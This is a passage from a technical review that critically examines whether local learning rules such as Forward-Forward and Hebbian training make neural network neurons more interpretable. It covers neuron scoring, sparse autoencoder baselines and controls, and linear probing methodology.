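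Across 430 neurons and 8,600 images, the explanations fit 82.9% of captions according to GPT-5.4-mini and 82.4% according to Gemini-3-Flash. Tang and colleagues compare these scores with a 50% threshold from similar work. The two models gave the same answer 91.0% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.687. Kappa adjusts for chance agreement, which is high here (about 71%) because both models usually answered yes. The calculation is $(0.910 - 0.713)/(1 - 0.713) \approx 0.69$.

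Tang and colleagues also claim that the neurons become more abstract with depth. The training did not specify levels of abstraction. Their examples are a first-layer neuron that responds to eggnog, a second-layer neuron that responds to chains, knots, padlocks, necklaces and hooks, and a third-layer neuron that responds to water in the background. The evidence consists of example images, with no measure of abstraction and no separate scores for each layer.

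Whether the second-layer neuron is monosemantic depends on whether "things that fasten or link" counts as one concept. Broader explanations in deeper layers could reflect increasing abstraction or just less selective neurons. To tell which, one would need to check whether the neuron responds to other fasteners, such as zips and buckles, but not to similar-looking objects that don't fasten anything.

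### Possible reasons for the high scores

The neuron with the lighthouses and pianos would get a perfect score in this evaluation. The language model wrote each explanation from the captions of the top 20 images, and the judges then tested it on the same captions. The evaluation left out images that activated the neuron weakly or not at all, so it could not penalize explanations that were incomplete or too broad. The agreement between the judges adds little evidence that the explanations are right, because both judges read captions by GPT-5.4-mini, which had also written the explanations.

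Selecting the most consistent neurons also raises the average score. On ImageNet, each layer needs at least one neuron for each of about 300 categories, so 20 neurons are at most about 7% of the layer. If scores in a layer were normally distributed with an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the top 7% would average about 0.84. Tang and colleagues selected neurons by CLIP similarity rather than by the final score, so the real effect would be smaller than in this example, by an amount that depends on how closely the two measures are related.

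The paper also doesn't explain where the figure of 430 neurons comes from. Selecting 20 neurons from each of three layers on two data sets gives 120, and 430 isn't a multiple of 20, so readers can't tell how strict the selection was.

Much of the coherence probably comes from CLIP, whose embeddings already place images with similar descriptions close together. Tang and colleagues used the same embeddings to decide which neurons had consistent images, and used captions to score them. They argue that their neurons can capture concepts that no single direction in CLIP's embedding space expresses, but this can be true only of the second and third layers. A first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of the embedding and sets negative results to zero, which leaves the order of its active images unchanged. If at least 20 images activate the neuron, its top 20 are therefore the top 20 along a single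 direction in that space.

The class groups are another likely cause. Because each group's training revolves around one category, its neurons should prefer that category under almost any learning rule. The paper reports no module trained with backpropagation, no random directions and no sparse autoencoder under the same scoring. The appendix contains only more example images. A few additional modules would help to identify the cause:

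| Comparison | Conclusion if it scores as high |
|---|---|
| Random directions in CLIP's embedding space | CLIP already provided the coherence |
| The same module before training | Training was unnecessary |
| The same module and objective, with errors passing between layers | The local rule was unnecessary |
| The same module without class groups | The class groups were unnecessary |

These experiments would take little compute, because the module is small and the CLIP embeddings can be reused. Until someone runs them, the scores show only that this procedure finds neurons whose top images people can describe, not that local learning made those neurons monosemantic.

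Tang and colleagues also trained networks from scratch, without CLIP:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward | 98.4% | 75.8% | 68.4% | 49.9% |
| Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward | 98.2% | 74.9% | 66.7% | 48.7% |
| Backpropagation | 98.8% | 87.9% | 91.7% | 65.9% |

Tang and colleagues did not score the neurons in these networks, which would be much better evidence about local learning because no pretrained model supplies their features. They describe the networks' accuracies as the best among Forward-Forward methods, but Papachristodoulou and colleagues had already reported higher accuracies in 2024 (99.4% on MNIST, 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 51.2% on CIFAR-100) with a version that had a trained classifier on top.

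### Claims for other local methods

Papachristodoulou and colleagues support their claim of greater transparency with feature maps for two handwritten digits, a 7 and a 4. In the last two layers, the channels assigned to the correct digit were more active on average than those assigned to other digits. Their loss trains the network to produce this difference, and the average reveals little about individual channels. The last layer of their CIFAR-10 network has 480 channels, or 48 per class, and a high average for the truck group could come from channels that detect wheels, channels that detect roads or channels that respond to several unrelated things.

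*Training convolutional neural networks with the Forward–Forward Algorithm* (Scodellaro, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) reports, based on class activation maps, that its networks learned meaningful and complementary features across layers. These maps highlight the parts of an image that support a classification. They can show that a network relied on a bird's head, but not whether any one neuron responds only to birds' heads.

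Testing single neurons in their networks would also require special care. A small filter can't detect a label in the corner of an image from every position, so Scodellaro and colleagues spread the label over the whole picture, in one version as a faint pattern of waves. A neuron might then respond to the waves instead of the object. They also developed labels that alter the shapes in the image, partly to keep the network from using such shortcuts on more complex pictures.

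Miličević and Grbić (2025), in *NM-Hebb*, scored individual filters and found large differences, but their method is not a local learning rule. It trains the whole network with backpropagation and adds a "Hebbian" penalty to one layer:

$$R = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{f=1}^{C} (\bar a_f - \bar w_f)^2$$

Here $C$ is the number of filters, $\bar a_f$ is the average activation of filter $f$ and $\bar w_f$ is its average weight. The penalty pulls these two averages together, which is not a Hebbian update. A small additional network adjusts the penalty's strength based on the current classification error. In a second phase, training also pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

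In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average filter in the penalized layer originally came within 20% of its maximum activation on 48% of images. That share fell to 27% after the first phase of NM-Hebb and to 19% after both phases. The filters became more selective, but this measure, like the sparsity scores, does not show whether a filter has one meaning.

Miličević and Grbić also used Network Dissection, a method that compares the image regions where a filter is most active with regions labelled by hand. A filter counts as a detector for a texture if its active regions and the regions labelled with that texture overlap by at least 5% of their combined area. The last block of the ordinary network had 74 texture detectors among its 512 filters. The number rose to 285 after the first phase and 314 after the second.

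The 5% threshold is lenient. If the filter's active area and the labelled texture are the same size, the filter can pass with less than 10% of its active area on the texture, even if it responds mostly to other things. The analysis also covered only textures, because other kinds of concept hardly ever reached the threshold.

Nearly all of the increase came in the first phase, so the penalty may well have changed what the filters detect. But NM-Hebb also raised accuracy from 88.7% to 93.7%, and the comparison doesn't include an ordinary network of equal accuracy. If anything, the result suggests that adding terms to the objective can make filters more selective in a network still trained with backpropagation.

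Nimmo and Mondragón (2025), in *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*, made a better-matched comparison. They trained three convolutional layers with a Hebbian rule and winner-take-all competition, then added a classifier trained with backpropagation. Over the last ten passes through the data, this network averaged 75.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as a network of the same architecture trained entirely with backpropagation. Competition was essential, as a simpler Hebbian version without it reached only 19.9%.

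They conclude, mainly from UMAP plots, that Hebbian learning makes networks more interpretable. UMAP places images with similar activations close together on a flat map. The Hebbian network's map had clear clusters for different classes, while the classes blended into each other in the backpropagation network's map. But UMAP works from the distances between activation vectors, and rotating the vectors does not change those distances. The map therefore cannot show whether individual neurons are monosemantic, and neither can task-information cost.

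Nimmo and Mondragón also generated images that strongly activate the first 25 neurons in each layer. They describe sharp edges and colour patterns in the first layer of the Hebbian network, and strong selectivity for vertical and horizontal structures in the first layer of the backpropagation network. They judged the images by eye and did not score the neurons, so the images don't clearly favour either learning rule.

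Their networks would still be a good starting point for a proper test, because they have the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy, and each was trained five times. The preprocessing would need to be matched first, because the Hebbian network received images that had been whitened to remove correlations between pixels, while the backpropagation network received ordinary ones. Whitening emphasizes edges, so it could affect which features the neurons learn under either rule.

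## Training sparse autoencoders on locally trained networks

Scoring neurons one at a time misses features that are spread across several neurons. In ResNet50, people recognized what dictionary elements responded to more often than what neurons responded to, and the same could be true in a locally trained network. A common tool for finding such features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. Fitting SAEs to every network in the comparison would help show whether a local rule makes a layer's features clearer or only aligns them with individual neurons.

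### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be the activations of a layer with $n$ neurons. An encoder computes $m$ latents $z_j$, usually with $m$ several times larger than $n$. Each latent has a direction $d_j$ in activation space, and a decoder adds up these directions to reconstruct the layer:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

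Training minimizes the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most latents to zero. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening their directions. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) replaces the penalty with a simpler rule that keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Researchers now call this version TopK. It suits comparisons between networks because the experimenter chooses the number of active latents directly.

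Three measures are standard. L0 is the average number of active latents per input. Explained variance is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the layer's average activation. The third measure is how much of the network's performance remains when the reconstruction replaces the layer. If $A$ is accuracy, the share kept is

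$$\frac{A_{\text{SAE}} - A_{\text{ablated}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{ablated}}}$$

where "ablated" means that the layer's activations carry no information about the input.

Most SAE research concerns language models, but SAEs also work on image networks. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains an SAE with 8,192 latents on 768-dimensional activation vectors and reports an explained variance of 0.9978 on test images. The paper favors this measure over raw reconstruction error, which depends on the scale of the activations. This dependence matters even more when comparing learning rules, which can produce activations of very different scales.

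### Before or after normalization

Forward-Forward divides a layer's activation vector by its length before passing it on, so an SAE can read the layer at two points.

Before this step, the vector's length still encodes the layer's goodness, but long vectors dominate the SAE's training. Suppose positive images produce vectors of length 10 and negative images vectors of length 1. A 10% reconstruction error then adds 1 to the squared error for a positive image and 0.01 for a negative one, so the dictionary would mostly describe positive images.

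After normalization, all images count equally, but the strength of one feature depends on the others. If a dog feature has strength 3 and nothing else is active, its normalized strength is 1. If a car feature of strength 4 is also active, at right angles to the dog feature, the dog feature's normalized strength falls to 0.6, although the dog is as visible as before. Normalization also removes goodness. If the layer represents "the label matches the picture" mainly through its overall activity, an SAE trained on the normalized activations could miss it.

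The earlier point seems the better default because one can calculate both the layer's goodness and the next layer's input from it. The analysis should still include the later point, which shows only what the next layer receives. Backpropagation networks without normalization should be analyzed at both points too, with their vectors divided by length only for the analysis.

The activations also need a common scale. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) compares networks that were trained differently, and standardizes the activations with each model's own mean and standard deviation before fitting SAEs. For sparse layers, one scale factor per network is safer than one per neuron, because standardizing each neuron would again let rarely active neurons dominate.

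For versions that put a label in the image, the SAE's training data should pair every picture with every label, as in the single-neuron tests, so that the SAE can separate the label from the picture.

### Performance kept without an end-to-end loss

Researchers usually measure how well a reconstruction preserves a language model's performance by the model's error in predicting the next word. A Forward-Forward network has no single loss at the output, but the experimenter can replace a layer's activations with the reconstruction and run the network's usual goodness-based classification. The layer's goodness and the next layer's input are then both computed from the reconstruction.

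This is a demanding test, because two labels can have nearly the same goodness. Suppose the correct label gives a goodness of 100 and the best wrong label gives 97. If reconstruction loses 6% of the first and 2% of the second, the values become 94.0 and 95.1, and the network picks the wrong label. The explained variance could still be high. With an SAE trained on normalized activations, the test can instead be too easy. If the experimenter rescales each reconstruction to the original length, the layer's goodness is correct whatever the dictionary contains.

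The ablated baseline also needs adapting. Setting the layer to zero leaves no length to divide by, so it is better to replace the layer's activations with their average. The other layers still contribute to the total, so ablating one layer may lower accuracy only slightly. If accuracy is 94% originally, 90% with one layer ablated and 93% with its reconstruction, the SAE has kept 75% of the layer's contribution, but that figure is calculated from a drop of only four percentage points.

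One alternative is to classify with that layer's goodness alone. This suits Forward-Forward, which *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* describes as fitting a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, rather than a single deep network.

Another way to test the SAE's reconstructions is with a fixed readout. The experimenter trains a linear classifier on the layer's original activations, freezes it and applies it to the reconstructions. A classifier retrained on the reconstructions could adapt to the SAE's errors and hide them. This test works for every learning rule, including Hebbian rules that don't define a goodness score. But it only measures whether the reconstructions preserve class information, which the network may use differently from the classifier. Goodness-based classification is closer to the network's own behaviour,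 so experimenters should report both scores for Forward-Forward networks.

### Dictionaries that copy the neurons

An SAE can get excellent scores on a sparse layer simply by copying its neurons. Suppose about 12 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are active for each input, which is close to what Tosato and colleagues' sparsity scores imply for the first Forward-Forward layer on MNIST. An SAE with 1,000 latents could copy one neuron with each latent. ReLU activations are never negative, so the encoder would pass them on unchanged. L0 would be about 12, explained variance would be 1, and the network would perform just as well using the SAE's output.

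These scores don't measure monosemanticity, because a copy of a neuron that responds to both zebras and keyboards also responds to both. Copying neurons would fail in a dense layer, where 12 copies would capture only 2.5% of the squared activity if 480 neurons were equally active. Comparing SAEs at the same L0 would therefore make the Forward-Forward layer look much easier to decompose just because fewer of its neurons are active.

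Training doesn't always produce latents that are copies of individual neurons. Suppose each input contains six concepts, and each concept activates its own pair of neurons with a strength of 1. A neuron can belong to many pairs, so it is polysemantic, but there are 499,500 possible pairs among 1,000 neurons. A dictionary of copies needs 12 latents for such an input, whereas a dictionary with one latent per pair needs six. The second also has a lower sparsity penalty, because its activations sum to $6\sqrt{2} \approx 8.5$ instead of 12 if directions have unit length.

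A TopK SAE with $k = 12$ has no such preference, because copying already gives zero error. With $k = 6$, copying loses half the squared activity and the dictionary of pairs loses none. The experiment should therefore include values of $k$ well below the number of active neurons and, for each value, report the explained variance from keeping only the $k$ most active neurons. An SAE has found structure beyond the individual neurons only if it beats this baseline. Even then, no dictionary can separate two concepts that activate exactly the same neurons in the same proportions.

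It also helps to measure how many latents are copies. For latent $j$, let

$$c_j = \max_i \frac{|d_{ij}|}{\lVert d_j\rVert_2}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the part of its direction that lies along neuron $i$. This is 1 for a copied neuron, 0.71 for an equal mixture of two neurons and about 0.11 for a random direction in a layer of 1,000. One could count a latent as a match if $c_j$ is above 0.9 and its activations also correlate strongly with the neuron's. The second condition matters because the encoder can make a latent fire on different inputs from the neuron its direction points to.

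The more important quantity is the interpretability gain, which is the latents' average score minus the neurons' average score, using the same images and scoring procedure for both. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of this kind on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. People asked to spot the word that didn't belong were right 57% of the time with the original dimensions and 71% with sparse codes. Agreement between people rose from 70% to 77%.

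The gain and the match rate are most informative together:

| Latents matching a neuron | Gain over neurons | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Small, and neurons score high | The layer's neurons are already fairly monosemantic |
| Many | Small, and neurons score low | The SAE copied polysemantic neurons |
| Few | Large | Clear features exist but extend over several neurons |
| Few | Small, and neurons score low | The SAE failed, or the layer has few features that people can describe |

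Suppose 70% of neurons are monosemantic in a Forward-Forward network and 40% in a backpropagation network, while for SAE latents the figures are 72% and 75%. An auditor who can only read neurons would prefer the Forward-Forward network, but one who can train an SAE would find about equally clear features in both and gain only the option of skipping that training.

The gain can also be small because the SAE recovers features badly. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified SAE generally fails to recover features fully unless they are extremely sparse. In one of its examples, a layer with two neurons holds three features. The first neuron carries $f_1$ and the second carries $f_2 - f_3$. For feature values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the neurons activate at 0.5 and 0.2, and the SAE recovers 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature, $f_2$, now looks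 weaker than $f_1$, which had a neuron to itself. SAEs may therefore work worst on the layers with the most superposition. If backpropagation produces more superposition than a local rule, the latents from the backpropagation-trained network could score low because the SAE failed, and the local rule would look better than it should.

### Features per dimension

SAEs can also provide an estimate of how much superposition a layer contains. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calculates the entropy of SAE activations to get an effective number of features, and counts a layer as being in superposition when this number exceeds its dimension. A standard way to turn entropy into a count is

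$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

where $p_j$ is latent $j$'s share of the total activation over all inputs. If 1,500 latents have equal shares, $F$ is 1,500, and a layer of 1,000 neurons has 1.5 features per dimension. Latents that are rarely or weakly active add little to the count.

If local learning reduces superposition, $F/n$ should be lower under a local rule than under backpropagation with the same objective, width and accuracy. But a lower ratio could also mean that the network represents fewer things. For example, a layer of width 1,000 with only ten class detectors would have a ratio of 0.01. The comparison therefore also needs a measure of how much the network represents, such as the number of labelled image properties that the latents can predict.

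Copied neurons also distort this estimate. In the layer where each of 1,000 neurons responds to two unrelated concepts, a dictionary that copies the neurons gives $F = 1{,}000$ and a ratio of exactly 1, which would indicate no superposition even though the layer responds to 2,000 concepts. Shi and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the packing degree, which is the number of features per dimension that a given kind of decoder can recover at a stated accuracy. It requires knowing the features in advance, so it is hard to use on photographs but feasible for artificial images in which the experimenter controls every shape, colour and position.

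*Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that adversarial training, which trains networks to resist deliberately misleading inputs, affects superposition differently depending on how demanding the task is for the network's size. The number of features can grow on simple tasks and shrinks on complex ones. This suggests that no learning rule will have one fixed effect on superposition. A local rule's effect at one width could reverse at another, so a study of local rules should vary both the width and the number of classes.

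### Good scores on random networks

An SAE can produce latents that people and language models find easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had another language model explain each one. That model then used its explanation to judge which marked words in a text had activated the latent.

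In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. The likely reason is that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve. In small artificial experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random layers can also make their inputs sparser. In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and earlier work on one-layer language models found a clear difference. The problem may therefore be less severe for the small networks that local rules can currently train, but nobody has checked this for image networks of that kind.

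Heap and colleagues did distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words and word pieces. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract ideas. In random models it stayed low, because most latents responded to one or a few particular words. For images, a similar check would measure how well colour, brightness or edge orientation predicts each latent's activation.

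Each trained network needs two random networks as controls. The first is a copy saved before training. The second has new random weights with the same mean and variance in each layer as the trained network. Heap and colleagues found that the second kind resembled trained models more closely on several measures than the original starting weights did. The second control matters for Forward-Forward because training can leave a layer with mostly positive weights and strongly negative biases, which alone could change how sparse the layer's activity is. This control should therefore keep the trained biases. Networks with random weights can't classify images by goodness, so measuring kept performance that way is meaningless for them, but measuring it with a fixed readout still works.

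### Random dictionaries on trained networks

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B while holding parts of each at or near their random starting values. The results below are for an SAE with an average of 160 active latents. "Single-latent accuracy" measures how well one latent predicts a concept, and the editing score measures whether changing latents alters one fact without disturbing others.

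| SAE | Explained variance | Single-latent accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

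That conclusion seems right, but the nearly random directions can still partly align with real features. They must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to the start, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In a stricter run with a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.691 and single-latent accuracy to 0.637, while the editing score was 0.681. With completely fixed directions, the editing score dropped much further. Fully trained SAEs were also significantly better than the restricted ones in 20 of 30 comparisons on editing and 21 of 30 on single-latent accuracy.

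A second experiment by Korznikov and colleagues gives a more direct reason to distrust reconstruction. They created artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common, and TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type recovered just three of the 3,200 features but still explained 67% of the variance.

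An auditor might be looking for rare features. A fault that affects one image in 10,000 contributes almost nothing to explained variance, so an SAE can miss it and still score well. The comparison between learning rules should therefore include the same kind of artificial test, matched to the width and sparsity of the actual layers, to measure how rare a feature can be before the chosen SAE misses it.

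Each SAE trained on the real networks should be judged by the difference between its results and those of a counterpart whose directions are fixed at random. In sparse layers, copied neurons will often be a harder baseline to beat, so the results should include both baselines.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries if their random starting weights differ. *PhysSAE* (2026) trains three SAEs on each of several networks that solve physics equations, then pairs the SAEs' latents to maximize total similarity. The average cosine similarity of the pairs was only about 0.35.

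Such figures need to be compared with a chance level. For two unrelated random dictionaries of 3,200 latents each in 100 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a latent and its closest counterpart in the other dictionary averages about 0.35. With 8,000 latents in 1,000 dimensions, the average is about 0.12. A similarity of 0.35 could therefore be meaningful in a wide layer even though it is no better than chance in a narrow one.

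Results also depend on how latents are matched between dictionaries. *Aligned Training* (2026) compares each latent with its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary, which allows several latents to share one match. *PhysSAE* uses stricter one-to-one pairing. *Aligned Training* also attributes the apparent stability of one earlier SAE design to starting every run with the same weights. Runs with different seeds must therefore have different starting weights, not just a different order of training data.

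More training data can help a great deal. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on fewer activations with one trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features closely matched after training on 5 million activations, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction at 5 million was already close to the result at 500 million.

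This is a practical problem for small image data sets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which give a fully connected layer 50,000 activation vectors, or 500,000 if each image appears with all ten labels. A convolutional layer with an 8-by-8 grid of positions gives 3.2 million, although vectors from neighbouring positions are similar. Small layers may need far less data than a language model. In one of Heap and colleagues' artificial tests, 10,000 examples were enough for an SAE to recover 512 features from 256 dimensions almost perfectly, but only with a well-chosen sparsity penalty. An experimenter can check whether there is enough data by also training SAEs on a half and a quarter of it and seeing whether the matches are still increasing as data is added.

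Stability also depends on the number of active latents, $k$. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that stability rises with more training data when $k$ is 64 or 128, but stays near zero at every amount of data when $k$ is 256. If one learning rule produces sparser layers than another, the same $k$ could be suitable for the first and far too high for the second. The paper also predicts which features will be stable from six statistics of a single training run. At $k = 64$, these statistics rank a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time, so they could help if several runs are too expensive.

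A feature that is unstable, meaning it is missing from a second SAE dictionary, isn't necessarily noise, because the second dictionary may describe the same region of activation space with different directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports evidence for this explanation. Unstable features tend to fall in regions that reappear across runs. Ghosh and colleagues, summarizing this work, note that these features also contribute little to reconstruction. Still, a label that changes with the SAE's random seed is a poor basis for an auditor's report.

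SAE latents that copy neurons could also make a local rule look better on stability. The neurons stay the same across SAE runs, so two dictionaries that copy them match perfectly. A sparse Forward-Forward layer could have highly reproducible latents for this reason alone. Studies should therefore report stability separately for latents that match a neuron and those that do not.

At least three SAEs per layer seem necessary, with their scores averaged before comparing learning rules. Each network still counts as one observation, however many SAEs it has.

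### The Hebbian Sparse Autoencoder

*Hebbian Sparse Autoencoder* (Kurdiukov and Razzhigaev, 2025) applies local learning to the SAE rather than to the network being studied. It uses a Hebbian rule with winner-take-all competition to train a dictionary on a small language model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent words and word pieces at the model's input. It also uses anti-Hebbian updates, which push latents apart by weakening connections between units that are active together. The units became highly selective for certain features of the embeddings.

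Hebbian learning and SAEs have a close mathematical connection. Suppose a single latent with activation $y$ and direction $w$ reconstructs the input as $\hat{x} = yw$. Holding $y$ fixed, gradient descent on the squared error changes the direction by

$$\Delta w \propto y\,(x - yw) = yx - y^2 w$$

which is Oja's rule. The full gradient has a second part, because changing $w$ also changes $y$ when the encoder and decoder share weights. The Hebbian update leaves that part out. With several active latents, the reconstruction also depends on all of them together. Kurdiukov and Razzhigaev accordingly describe their Hebbian updates as approximately minimizing reconstruction error, and their anti-Hebbian updates as similar to a sparsity penalty. Their dictionary reconstructed the embeddings less well than an SAE trained with backpropagation. Another abstract of the study attributes this to the approximate,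 hand-tuned nature of the Hebbian updates.

The study doesn't test whether locally trained networks have more monosemantic features, because its language model was trained in the usual way. The local Hebbian rule trained only the dictionary used to examine the model's embeddings. Any features in those embeddings existed before Hebbian learning began, so even a perfect dictionary would show only that a local rule can find them.

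One version of the hypothesis is more plausible if Hebbian learning with competition approximates an SAE. A wide Hebbian layer inside a network may then act as a sparse dictionary of its own input, and its neurons could be as readable as SAE latents. If so, the latents of an SAE trained on that layer should mostly copy its neurons and be little more interpretable than they are, and the neurons themselves should score high on interpretability. Researchers should test this with an ordinary SAE on every network, because a Hebbian SAE might suit Hebbian layers better than others.

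No published work appears to have trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a locally trained network. Two searches of arXiv on 5 December 2026 found none. The nearest result was a paper by Tang and colleagues, which presents Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward as an alternative to SAEs for getting monosemantic neurons. The method divides neurons into class groups instead of using a sparsity penalty. Fitting an SAE to their module and scoring the SAE's latents alongside the module's neurons would be a first experiment that needs little compute.

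## Probing layers for concepts

Probing measures how well a layer's activations predict a concept that the experimenter has chosen, such as "striped". This suits comparisons between learning rules, because the experimenter can use the same list of concepts for every network. Neuron scores and sparse autoencoders start from the activations instead, and someone then has to work out what those activations mean.

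A linear probe is a classifier with one weight per neuron. If the layer's activations are $x$, the probe gives the probability that the concept is present as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The experimenter freezes the network, fits $w$ and $b$ on images labelled for the concept, and measures accuracy on other images. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Alain and Bengio fitted such a probe to every layer of deep image networks and found that classes were easier to separate in deeper layers.

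Rotation doesn't change the accuracy of a probe that reads the whole layer, just as it doesn't change task-information cost, so probe accuracy can't show whether a concept has its own neuron. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) notes more generally that linear probes measure whether a feature is accessible but do not disentangle overlapping features.

A sparse probe is limited to $k$ neurons. With $k=1$, it is a threshold on one neuron's activation, and rotating the layer's activations can ruin its performance. The performance gap between the best single-neuron probe and a probe on the whole layer therefore measures how concentrated the concept is in one neuron.

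### Two layers with the same accuracy

The numbers in this example are invented. Two networks each have a layer of 1,000 neurons. An experimenter probes both layers for stripes, using a test set in which half the images are striped.

| Probe | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Best single neuron | 86% | 64% |
| Best 5 neurons | 88% | 75% |
| Best 50 neurons | 90% | 87% |
| Whole layer | 90% | 90% |

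The whole-layer probe is 90% accurate in both networks, but the best single neuron scores 4 points lower in Network A and 26 points lower in Network B. Since guessing gives 50%, the best neuron in Network A provides $(86-50)/(90-50) = 90\%$ of the layer's improvement over chance, compared with 35% in Network B. Someone who reads neurons one at a time could find stripes in Network A but would probably miss them in Network B.

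A small gap does not prove that the neuron is monosemantic. Suppose the best neuron responds to stripes but also to every ladder, and ladders make up 2% of the images without stripes. The response to ladders then lowers the probe's accuracy by only one percentage point. The experimenter still has to check what else activates the neuron, as in the scoring procedure above.

A large gap doesn't prove that neurons are polysemantic either. Five neurons could each detect stripes of a different orientation. If each orientation accounts for a fifth of the striped images, a probe with the best single neuron finds only 20% of them and scores 60%, while a probe with all five scores 100%. Each neuron has one clear meaning, but "striped" is a broader concept than any of them represents. Reporting accuracy for several values of $k$ helps identify such cases.

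### Controls for probes

A linear probe with 1,000 weights can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 images perfectly, even a random one, so its accuracy on those images is not evidence that the layer represents the concept. Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe shows how much it can memorize. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* uses a similar control for decoders that reconstruct a network's input. On new images, a probe fitted to shuffled labels should score at chance. If it does better, the test is flawed, perhaps because near-duplicate photographs appear in both sets.

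Concepts that group whole classes need a different random control. If a layer separates the ten CIFAR-10 classes well, a linear probe can read almost any grouping of them, so 95% accuracy for "animal" may mean little. The experimenter should also probe random groupings of six classes against four. If these score 94%, the layer has learned the classes but represents "animal" little better than an arbitrary grouping.

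Selecting the best neuron and reporting its accuracy on the same images biases the accuracy upward. If 1,000 independent neurons carried no information about stripes and each were tested on 200 images, their accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points around 50%, and the highest would be about 61.5%. Choosing the neuron and its threshold on one set of images and reporting its accuracy on another removes this bias.

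Layer width matters even with held-out images, because a layer with more neurons is more likely to contain one that matches the concept well. If one layer has 1,000 live neurons and another has 400, the experimenter can draw 400 at random from the larger layer, find the best one, and average its score over many draws. Whole-layer probes should use the same 400 neurons. Comparing the best neuron with the best of an equal number of random directions shows whether the concept lines up with individual neurons better than with random directions.

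Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. With a simple probe, success is more likely to come from the layer and not from the probe, but a simple probe can also miss information that the layer contains. For example, the network in *How GPT learns layer by layer* learned to predict legal moves in Othello, and researchers at first used nonlinear probes to read the state of the board from its activations. Neel Nanda later showed that a linear probe was enough if the pieces were labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". So a linear probe can fail because the experimenter has defined the concept differently from the network. Probes could underestimate locally trained networks for the same reason if the list of concepts comes from research on backpropagation networks.

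### Why class labels are a circular test

If the auxiliary classifier in a local loss is linear, it is already a linear probe for the class. Fitting a new probe afterward mostly measures whether training worked, so comparing its accuracy with that of a probe on an ordinary hidden layer gives only weak evidence of whether local learning organizes concepts better.

Supervised Forward-Forward has a similar problem. *The Trifecta* (2023) points out that every layer has the same objective, whereas in backpropagation only the last layer has one. One can therefore measure each Forward-Forward layer's accuracy from its goodness, without a probe, and Adamson found that this accuracy correlated with the whole model's. A probe could also read the class from the label in the input, unless the experimenter uses the label controls described earlier.

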